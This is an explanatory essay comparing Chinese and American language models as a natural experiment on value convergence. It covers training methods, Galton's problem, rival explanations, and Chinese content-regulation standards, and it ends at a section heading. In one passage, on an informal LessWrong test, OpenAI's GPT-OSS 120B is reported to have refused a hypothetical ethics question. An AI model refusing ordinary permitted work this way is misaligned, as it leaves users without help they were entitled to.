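# Chinese and Western Language Models as a Natural Experiment on Value Convergence

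## Chinese and American models and the idea of a natural experiment

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies in the United States and China make most of the leading models. People use them to draft letters, write software and look things up, and some also ask them questions about right and wrong. Models from different companies often give similar answers to these moral questions, and researchers have not settled why.

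In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese models a standard moral questionnaire, and all ten answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. This is surprising because a 2023 Chinese law requires AI services to produce content that will "uphold core socialist values" (quoted in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*).

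Capable models may arrive at similar values regardless of where companies train them or on what data. Or the Chinese models may have inherited American values from English web text or from the outputs and training recipes of American laboratories. "Value convergence" refers to the similarity itself, whatever its cause.

### The developers

Four Chinese developers matter most for the comparison. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory, started in 2023 with backing from the hedge fund High-Flyer and became famous outside China with its R1 model in January 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University and makes GLM. Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax also make models. The American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok).

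Here, a model is Chinese or American according to its developer's country, though it can be built on a model from the other country. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reports that the American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on top of the Chinese model Kimi.

The models that many studies call "Western" are nearly always American. The main exception, France's Mistral, appears in only a few of the comparisons. The same is true of "Western values". Haslett and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of Americans and Chinese people, so a Chinese model that resembles the Americans in the sample may not resemble Swedes or Poles.

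Many people outside China use Chinese models. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models through one interface. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, six of the site's nine most used models in the week to 22 November 2026 were Chinese, up from one a year earlier. Those six handled 111 trillion tokens (chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word), while the three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion.

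OpenRouter's data give a skewed picture of the market because they exclude everything that goes through model developers' own apps and interfaces or through cloud providers. The site probably also attracts price-conscious customers. In July 2026 a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model and about 87 cents from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Still, Gordon puts Chinese models' share at 57 percent of the tokens that US firms used on the site in one July week, and the named customers of Chinese models include Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash.

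Most Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine what a model writes. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own machines. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private, with Meta's Llama as the best-known exception. Researchers can therefore study many Chinese models more closely than GPT or Claude, for example by running them without the filters on the developer's website.

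### How a model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large amount of text. At each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights so that the token which really did come next gets a higher probability. Formally, it makes this sum smaller:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

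Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it given all the preceding tokens. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion training tokens for the larger of its two models.

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It mostly just continues text. If you give it the opening of a sermon, it will continue the sermon, and if you give it half of a racist joke, it may well finish it. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. A base model can still express some attitudes more often than others, because they are more common in its training text.

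Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer usually starts with example answers for the model to imitate. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring program grades them, and training makes the better-graded kind more likely. For qualities such as politeness or harmlessness there is no answer key, so the scoring program has to learn from preference data, which are judgements of which of two answers is better. A common method gives each answer a score $r$ and fits the scores so that

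$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either, and when answer A leads by 3 points, the judge picks it about 95 times in 100. Whatever the judges care about shapes $r$, and through $r$ the model. This is the most direct way for somebody's values to enter a model. The judges were originally people. *Model Maps* (2026), a proposal for documenting where models come from, explains that developers now also use other models as judges. If the judging model came from another company, its slant can carry over to the model being trained.

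The last technique that matters here is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *Model Maps* reserves the word for cases where the developer wants the student to mimic the teacher, and notes that public debate stretches it to cover almost any use of machine-written training data. DeepSeek distils its own models. It first trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and then trained a single student on all of them. The student writes an answer, and training reduces the gap between the probabilities that student and teacher assign to it:

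$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{student}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{student}}(y)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}\right]$$

The average is over answers $y$ that the student produces. It does not separate the teacher's skill at algebra from its opinions, and distilled models can take on the preferences of the model they copy. This could affect the comparison if a company distills another company's models, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of GPT.

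Values can enter a model through the pretraining text, the example answers, the preference data or a teacher model. The later stages have become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

### Elicited values

Elicited values are the preferences and judgements that a model expresses when someone asks it a question or makes it choose. For example, researchers ask a model to rate how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, or to pick between two outcomes. The term describes only the model's output and makes no claim about what lies behind it. Similarly, Haslett and colleagues define moral values, for the purposes of their study, as responses to two surveys.

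There are good reasons for this restraint. A model's answer is sampled from a set of probabilities, so the same question can produce a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. Assigning the model a nationality in the prompt can also shift the answer. Human survey answers are also unreliable evidence of what people believe, but researchers can compare them with how those people live. They have much less to compare a model's answers with, and a late round of training can teach a model to recite a position on Taiwan without changing anything else it would write about politics.

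Researchers can still compare models despite these problems, because they can check whether two models give similar answers to a set of questions without settling whether either model has beliefs. The conclusion is narrower, however, since agreement on a questionnaire does not show whether the models would also agree when they have to choose, or when someone asks in another language.

### What a natural experiment needs

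Researchers could isolate the sources of a model's values by training many models, varying the text and the preference data one at a time, and asking all of them the same questions. This is too expensive at the scale of the leading models. Instead, researchers can compare models from Chinese and American companies, which happen to work under different conditions.

Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, use the term "natural experiment" for any event or process outside the researcher's control that exposes one group to something and leaves another unexposed or less exposed. One of their examples is the minimum price per unit of alcohol that Scotland introduced in 2018. England had no such policy, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions between the two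 countries. Other writers reserve the term for cases where assignment to the groups is as good as random. Craig and colleagues consider that definition too narrow and hard to pin down, and treat random-like assignment as one end of a spectrum.

The comparison is informative only under certain conditions. The treatment must differ in practice between groups that are otherwise similar. Each group must also be exposed only to its own treatment. If many Scots had driven to Carlisle for cheap vodka, the two populations would have ended up more alike than if everyone had bought alcohol in their own country. Finally, researchers must measure the outcome in the same way in both places.

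Chinese and American models meet some of these conditions better than others. The treatment seems to differ, since Chinese developers answer to a state that regulates what models may write, while American developers largely set their own rules. It is doubtful that the two groups are otherwise similar, because Chinese laboratories have had restricted access to the best chips since 2022 and often work with less money. Measurement also requires some care because much of DeepSeek's censorship is in its official app and website, as ChinaFile notes, so a downloaded copy can answer the same question differently.

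The main weakness of this comparison is leakage, because text, model outputs, published methods and people all cross borders. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, for example, studied at both Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon. James Wang, a technology investor, even told ChinaFile that "the data everyone uses is largely the same". Leakage is a bigger problem here than in the Scottish alcohol study, where it would have hidden the difference researchers were looking for. The striking result with Chinese and American models is a similarity, which leakage can itself produce. A difference that persists despite leakage is therefore easier to interpret than a similarity.

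### Galton's problem

Anthropologists met this difficulty in the nineteenth century. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs in some 350 societies. Certain customs tended to occur together, and Tylor took this as evidence that societies pass through a general sequence as they grow more complex. The statistician Francis Galton objected in the *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* (1889) that societies borrow customs from their neighbours and inherit them from common ancestors, so many of the 350 might be repeated counts of the same case. He described customs from a common source as duplicate copies of an original (reported in Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018, *Parasites and politics*).

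The objection still applies. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) reanalysed twelve published correlations across countries. Half were compatible with no association once the analysis controlled for geographical closeness and common cultural descent. They also simulated datasets in which neighbouring nations were very similar but the two variables had no causal connection. Ordinary regression found a spurious relationship in as many as 77 percent of these datasets.

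The argument about societies applies almost unchanged to language models. Shared web text corresponds to common descent, and distillation corresponds to borrowing. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) observes that models in general are not independent systems, because they learn from similar data and newer ones learn partly from what older ones wrote. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) concludes that agreement between models may come from what they inherited rather than from independent reasoning.

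How much this matters is a question of arithmetic. If $n$ models all resemble one another to a degree $\rho$ because of common ancestry (0 for none, 1 for identical copies), they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten models with $\rho = 0.5$ this comes to 1.8. A hundred models do hardly better, at just under 2, so testing more models of the same stock is no cure. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, but some of the kinship is plain from the list of models in the moral survey study. The ten Chinese models include two each from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the ten American ones come from just four companies.

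Anthropologists deal with relatedness between societies in two main ways. They pick societies that are far apart, or they draw up a family tree and correct for it. Neither is easy to do with language models. No major developer is known to have trained a leading model in isolation from the English-language web, and companies do not publish the records needed for a family tree. Haslett and colleagues point out that even DeepSeek and Meta, which release their weights, do not release their training data. Bromham and colleagues insist that researchers without a family tree should still not treat related cases as unrelated, and that rough information about kinship is better than none. Some rough information exists for models. Comparing a model with itself, say in English and in Chinese, also avoids part of the problem, because both sets of answers come from the same weights.

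## Competing explanations of similar values and what each predicts

Models may show similar values for several reasons. Under convergent formation, capable models arrive at similar values even when companies train them separately on different material. Under shared bias, models are alike because they acquired the same bias from common text, copied outputs or common training methods. The tests could also make models look more alike than they are. If values instead follow the developer's country, Chinese and American models should differ.

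### Convergent formation

The best-developed argument for convergence is about how models represent things in general. A model turns each word or picture into a long list of numbers called a representation, and things it treats as similar get similar lists. The same position in the list means something different in each model, so researchers cannot compare two models' lists directly, but they can check whether items with similar lists in one model also have similar lists in the other.

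Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found the $k$ nearest neighbours of each of $n$ items in model A, did the same in model B, and averaged the overlap:

$$m(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

$N_A(i)$ is the set of item $i$'s neighbours in model A. A score of 1 means every item has the same neighbours in both models. Two unrelated models would score about $k/(n-1)$ by chance, which is 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand items.

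Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They also gave language models captions from Wikipedia and vision models the matching pictures, and the better language models had representations more like those of the vision models. They conclude that models are approaching a single statistical model of reality, which they name after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They reason that text and pictures come from the same world, so a model that becomes good enough at handling either must learn the same structure.

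They suggest three pressures in this direction. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. A larger model is more likely to have the best solution within its reach. And neural networks favour simple solutions, larger ones more strongly. They also prove a result for an idealised world, in which a model learns to tell which observations occur close together. It ends up scoring the similarity of $a$ and $b$, up to a constant, as

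$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would produce. If every event leaves exactly one distinct trace in text and one in pictures, these frequencies are the same in both, and so are the similarities.

The proof fails when one kind of data lacks information that the other has. The paper's example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but very hard to convey in a photograph. This seriously weakens any extension of the argument to values, because the best evidence for the hypothesis is agreement between language and vision models, and pictures contain little information about values. The similarity between those models reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot. They add that researchers tend to build systems that resemble people, which could produce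 convergence by itself. Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four authors, objects in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* that the Wikipedia captions and pictures contained very similar information by design.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated models, because longer lists of numbers produce more accidental similarity and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling how items were paired between two models and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation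 Hypothesis?* (2026) then found that a network of links spanning all the items also agreed in all 204 pairs of models tested, though exact distances agreed less well.

There is good evidence that some structure converges across models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that models could share a statistical pattern, or even a spurious correlation, without capturing reality.

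### From shared concepts to shared values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to values in *Utility Engineering*. They found that models' preferences become more similar as the models become more capable, and suggest that "evaluative" representations may converge as descriptive ones do. However, they think the likely cause is pretraining on overlapping data, which would make their finding a case of shared bias.

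Two models could agree perfectly about which concepts are neighbours and still have different values, just as two people can agree that euthanasia is more like assisted suicide than like tax fraud but disagree about whether it is ever right. Many philosophers think that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. To explain similar values, convergent formation therefore also needs a step from understanding the world to preferring some outcomes over others.

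One candidate for this step is the logic of living together. A society that cared only about making paperclips and one that cared only about making staples would both do better with rules against theft. Another candidate is reasoning. The LessWrong post *preliminary evidence for value convergence in ai models* describes a small test in which models had to advise a mining company on whether to use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour. They were told to reason from first principles and not appeal to any existing consensus. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, clearly rejected the plan on moral grounds in 10 of 20 trials, and the Chinese model Qwen 3 32B did so in 16. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, ranked as the most capable in the post, refused to answer. With so few trials the difference could be chance, and the author classified the answers alone. All the models had been through post-training,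 and the author accepts that the real test would use a base model.

The LessWrong essay *convergent abstraction hypothesis* proposes a more modest version. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both have to swim fast, but that shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, evolved a different one. Likewise, models may form similar concepts because they face similar pressures and data, and a different design or training method could break the similarity. For example, image classifiers recognize apples as people do, but a very slight change to the picture can make them confidently label it a toaster. Two models' ideas of goodness could similarly match on ordinary questions but differ on strange ones.

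### Common text

About half of the text on the web is in English, according to estimates cited by Haslett and colleagues, so a Chinese developer who needs trillions of tokens will probably use a lot of English text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, citing earlier studies, that such text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated and rich societies, and that this skew may persist when models work in several languages.

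Text alone also seems to be enough for a model to organise moral ideas. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examined the OLMo models, from the American institute Ai2, for directions in their internal representations that correspond to moral themes such as care and sanctity. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. This suggests that the models represent moral themes as distinct but related. The measurements don't show which of these themes the models favour.

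*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that pretraining affects preferences. It studied reward models, the scoring programs that developers use in post-training, which usually start out as language models. Those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships. When prompted for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based reward model favoured "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one "Love". The difference persisted when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and it was already present in the pretrained language models.

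This result supports only part of the common-text explanation. Pretraining influenced the models' preferences, but two American companies with access to the same web produced models with different ones. The result also fits poorly with convergent formation. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and it generally widened as the models got larger. If greater capability made models' values more similar, the gap should have narrowed. Still, this trend comes from one question and two model families.

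### Copied outputs

Distillation would explain how American values reached Chinese models without anyone in China choosing them. Besides OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek, Haslett and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of a DeepSeek model identifying itself as GPT-4. They also point out that distillation does not explain why the teacher model has American values.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to open-ended requests, such as describing a phone case. DeepSeek-V3's answers scored 0.81 for similarity in meaning with GPT-4o's and 0.82 with those of Alibaba's Qwen-Max, so they were about as close to the American model's answers as to the other Chinese model's. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also used some of the same phrases about the phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with machine-written text as possible causes,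 but could not check this.

### Common training aims

Post-training may make models alike even if nobody copies anyone's outputs, because developers commonly aim for an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. Haslett and colleagues connect this aim to their moral questionnaire, in which the models and the American participants rated statements about care for others highest, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. Training a model not to harm people could push it towards the American pattern. This explanation works less well for their other survey, in which the models found homosexuality more justifiable and corporal punishment less justifiable than Chinese participants did. Training for harmlessness would lead to those answers only if someone had already decided what counts as harm.

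Chinese and Western developers seem to worry about similar things. In *Import AI 422*, Clark (2025) reports that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed the safety of about 20 Chinese and Western models, and that its concerns and results resembled those of Western laboratories. A few shared aims could also have wide effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) warn that values are interrelated, so training a model towards one can change its behaviour on another.

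### An artefact of the tests

Any two answers to the same question are somewhat similar because they share a topic. Jiang and colleagues compared their high similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are close to zero. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison with answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic does not explain all of the similarity.

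Tests of values have a similar problem. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* examines a test that ranks 265 values by how strongly a model's answers favour each. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, refusing to help often counts as the most favourable answer. The rankings of many leading models closely followed how readily they refuse requests, with Claude models at one end and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 at the other. Two models could therefore appear to agree on dozens of values because both refuse readily.

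### Values that follow the developer's country

The rival expectation is that Chinese models express Chinese values, since Chinese law requires them to express socialist values. Haslett and colleagues cite early evidence for this, a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values while two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist ones. But that study tested only four models, and its human comparison group was 30 Chinese university students.

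### What each explanation predicts

The predictions differ most clearly when each explanation is considered alone. China-sensitive questions are about topics, such as Taiwan or Tiananmen, on which the Chinese authorities have an official position or restrict discussion.

| Explanation | Base models | Post-trained models | China-sensitive and other moral questions | Prompt language | Growing capability | Change of test format |
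|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent formation | Capable ones already alike | Alike even if training aims differ | Alike on most; trained exceptions on China | Little effect | More alike | Agreement stays |
| Common text | Alike as far as their text overlaps | Alike unless post-training separates them | Less alike where Chinese and English texts disagree | Answers move towards views common in that language | More alike, as models fit the same text better | Agreement mostly stays |
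| Distillation from American models | Less alike than after post-training | Most alike between teacher and student, quirks included | Teacher's answers on both, unless retrained | Teacher's pattern carries over | Depends on the teacher | Agreement strongest in chat-style answers |
| Common post-training aims | Less alike | Alike, especially about harm | Alike on harm; apart where Chinese developers add aims | Weaker agreement in languages with little post-training | More alike only if post-training becomes more thorough | Weaker agreement outside the assistant role |
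| Test artefact | No stable pattern | Alike on some tests only | No national split except through refusals | Changes with the translation | More alike, as models follow instructions better | Agreement shrinks or vanishes |
| Developer's country | Slightly apart, if their text differs | Two national groups | Apart on both, most of all on China | Groups stay apart in both languages | Groups stay apart | Split stays |

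Comparing base models is the most useful test of whether post-training causes the similarity. If Chinese and American base models already express similar values, shared post-training aims cannot be the whole cause. The test is imperfect because recent pretraining text contains chatbot answers posted online, so a model can copy other chatbots before post-training begins. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that the similarity in models' writing is already latent in base models, though this finding concerns features such as choice of metaphor.

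Growing capability is a poor test of these explanations, since several of them predict that better models will have more similar values. Researchers also have to compare model families with each other. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families each became more tightly clustered over successive versions, but this can happen within each family without the families becoming more alike.

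A split over Taiwan would not refute convergent formation either, because a late round of training could have added it. A split between Chinese and Western models over divorce or euthanasia would be much stronger evidence against it. Varying the prompt language helps to distinguish the common text explanation from convergent formation. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the weight of different moral values in models' reasoning changes with the language. This fits common text better, although poor translation or weaker skill in some languages could have the same effect.

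Several causes can also operate at once. A Chinese model's moral vocabulary could come mostly from English text, its caution from standard post-training, and its answer on Taiwan from Chinese law.

### What the comparison cannot separate

All these models learn from human writing. Suppose that Chinese and American models agreed completely on every moral question. Let $E$ be this agreement, $F$ convergent formation and $T$ common human text. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two explanations after seeing the evidence:

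$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(T \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid T)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(T)}$$

Both explanations predict agreement. If they make it equally probable, the first fraction on the right is 1, so observing agreement does not change the odds. Asking the models more questions does not help as long as both explanations predict the same answers.

Agreement between models with less in common would be better evidence. Quanta Magazine makes the same point about representations. Models trained on the same data may only be getting better at capturing its quirks, so similarity is more convincing between models trained on different data, and more convincing still between models trained on different kinds of data. For values, a first step would be to train one model only on Chinese text and another only on English text, using text that predates chatbots and excludes translations, and to compare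 the models before any post-training. Agreement would then rule out distillation and shared training aims, and would make shared text a much weaker explanation.

Chinese and Western models could have similar values even if they shared no training text, because humans wrote what both learned from. Chinese and English writers alike have bodies, raise children and live in large groups of mostly unrelated people. In the discussion of *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, one commenter argues that human moral instincts evolved for this kind of life, and that a species organised like social insects might not share them.

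To go further, researchers would need capable systems that had never learned from human writing, perhaps agents that developed among other agents in a simulated world. They would have to infer these agents' values from their behavior, since they could not give them a questionnaire. Researchers could afford small versions of either experiment, but convergent formation is a claim about capable models, so finding different values in two small ones would not refute it.

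## How rules, data and preference training differ between the two countries

Chinese and American rules on political content differ sharply. A Chinese company has to satisfy a regulator about its chatbot's answers before releasing it to the public, while an American company does not. Differences in training text and preference data are harder to judge because most developers publish little about either.

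### The Interim Measures

China's core rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. They are administrative rules, although ChinaFile calls them a law. Seven central government bodies issued them jointly, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). China still has no national law devoted to AI, though Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that officials promised in November to speed up work on one.

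Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the core socialist values, an official list of twelve ideals that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. The list includes patriotism and harmony but also freedom, equality and democracy, so on its own it gives an engineer little guidance. The prohibitions that follow are more specific, and bar content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. The article also requires developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith, sex or age, and to respect privacy and copyright, much of which could also appear in an American company's policies.

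Other articles require developers to use training text from lawful sources and to give the people who label data clear rules and training. A provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report the case. Inspectors can demand to know where the training data came from and how workers labelled it, so the regulator may know things about Chinese models that outside researchers cannot find out.

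### Registration with the Cyberspace Administration

Any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" also needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The phrase is broad enough to cover most general-purpose chatbots. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two filings, one for the algorithm with the central CAC and one for the generative service with its provincial office. Products that only call another company's filed model register locally instead.

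Filing has become routine. *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* (Yu) counted 40 approved models and applications in early 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These are counts of services, so the number of distinct models is probably smaller.

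### What the technical standards require

In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which turned the values clause into requirements companies can test. Companies assess themselves against the document, or hire someone to do it, and submit the results when they file. The document lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values and closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, the rights of other people, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine.

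The requirements begin with the training text. Before collecting from a website or dataset, the company must sample it and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mostly means containing one of the first 29 risks. The company samples again after collection and filters what remains. People then read at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. Keyword searches and automatic classifiers also check at least a tenth of the whole corpus, and at least 98 percent of the text they check must pass.

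These limits still allow a lot of unwelcome text. Two percent of DeepSeek-V4's training text, for example, would be 660 billion tokens. The document also allows foreign text if developers "reasonably" match it with domestic text. It gives no ratio, so a corpus with a lot of English could pass.

To test the model's answers, the company then writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, including at least 50 for each of the 17 risks related to socialist values and discrimination. It draws 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of every risk. The company also tests refusals with two other banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of 300 questions drawn from the first bank and no more than 5 percent of 300 drawn from the second.

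The second bank must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics at all would fail. Developers have to teach the model acceptable answers to many of these questions, which gives them a reason to train it on official positions as well as refusals.

Both this document and the national standard that followed it define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so companies that follow them cannot reach the 90 percent threshold just by placing a filter between the model and the user. Some of the required behaviour has to be in the weights. Yu describes early Chinese chatbots as using both training towards official values and a separate keyword filter that cuts off the conversation.

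China's national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Baidu and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it. It keeps the earlier thresholds for source text, safe answers and refusals, though the refusal figures are now in an appendix "for reference". Its requirements no longer include a ban on training with information that China blocks, a rule that services built on another company's model must use a filed one, or an instruction to steer conversations towards "positive" content.

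The standard also requires the test questions to cover every language a service supports, such as Chinese and English. A developer that trained its model to give approved answers only in Chinese would risk failing. This matters for any study that asks a Chinese model the same question in two languages.

It is hard to know how strictly companies follow these requirements. They write the test questions themselves, and the editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that China can enforce the more demanding parts while its developers compete so fiercely. The thresholds are better evidence of what the state wants than of how any particular model behaves.

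A related draft standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), requires companies to log the web address or supplier of their training text. When fine-tuning data comes from an AI system, they must also record the model, its version and when it generated the data. China finalised the standard in April 2025, but the translators had found no public copy of the final text by that November. If the final text includes this clause, Chinese companies' records should show how much they trained on the outputs of American models, which would be useful to researchers if they could see them.

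### Changes in 2026

The newer rules mostly extend supervision to more products. In July, separate measures on chatbots that imitate human companions came into force, and the CAC announced that the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The CAC also asked for comments that month on a complete revision of its general rules for internet services. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft adds a section on AI and makes the Party's leadership and the core socialist values guiding principles for all such services. That would restate the values clause at a higher level without changing its content.

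### Foreign users and downloadable weights

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public, and no article mentions downloadable weights. The rules therefore don't cover a programmer in Berlin who runs Qwen on a private computer or, on a plain reading, a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad.

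China's rules can still affect what users abroad see. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also serve the public in China, so they have to train and test models for that market. If they publish the same weights abroad, foreign users get whatever was trained into the model, but not the filters that run on the developers' own servers. A company could train a separate foreign version, but this costs money and the rules do not require it.

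ChinaFile found no clear sign that the Chinese government minds people removing the censorship from downloaded models, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang promised that China would share open-source technology more freely. This permissive approach may change, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports draft export controls that treat transferring a technology differently from offering access to a service. Such controls would restrict who receives Chinese technology but would not directly change the opinions a model expresses.

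American models are barely exposed to China's rules. Their developers do not offer chatbots to the public in mainland China, and Article 20 lets the authorities block foreign services that break the rules.

### The American side

No American law requires a chatbot to uphold a set of national values. Some output is illegal, such as sexual images of children, but a federal ban on criticising the government or its history would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. State laws have focused on other matters. For example, the AI law that Illinois's governor signed in July 2026 covers the safety of the most advanced systems.

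The closest federal counterpart is an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires developers not to build in partisan judgements, and the order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to exclude. Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions or specification.

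The order sets conditions for selling models to the US government, a very large customer. A company can ignore it and still sell to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that fails its assessment risks losing its home market. The order could still influence the models the public uses, because training a separate version for the government is expensive. The US government also wants to shape the values in exported models, and its 2025 AI Action Plan calls for leading open models "founded on American values", as ChinaFile notes.

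The companies write more detailed rules of their own. Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude in 2023. It drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources, and included instructions to consider non-Western perspectives. Anthropic replaced it with a much longer document in January 2026. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets an objective point of view as the default on contested questions.

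Written principles can be used directly in training. In Anthropic's original method, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a set of principles. A model then compared pairs of answers according to the same principles, and its choices became preference data. The principles can thus affect thousands of judgements on subjects they never mention.

Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that it is a mistake to equate these company rules with Chinese censorship, as some users do. She said American restrictions mostly serve safety and are open to public debate, while Chinese developers cannot appeal against the state's restrictions. For the experiment, what the rules cover matters more than who sets them. The Chinese standards and the American documents require much the same behaviour on discrimination, privacy and physical harm,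 and differ mainly on matters concerning the state.

### What developers disclose about their text

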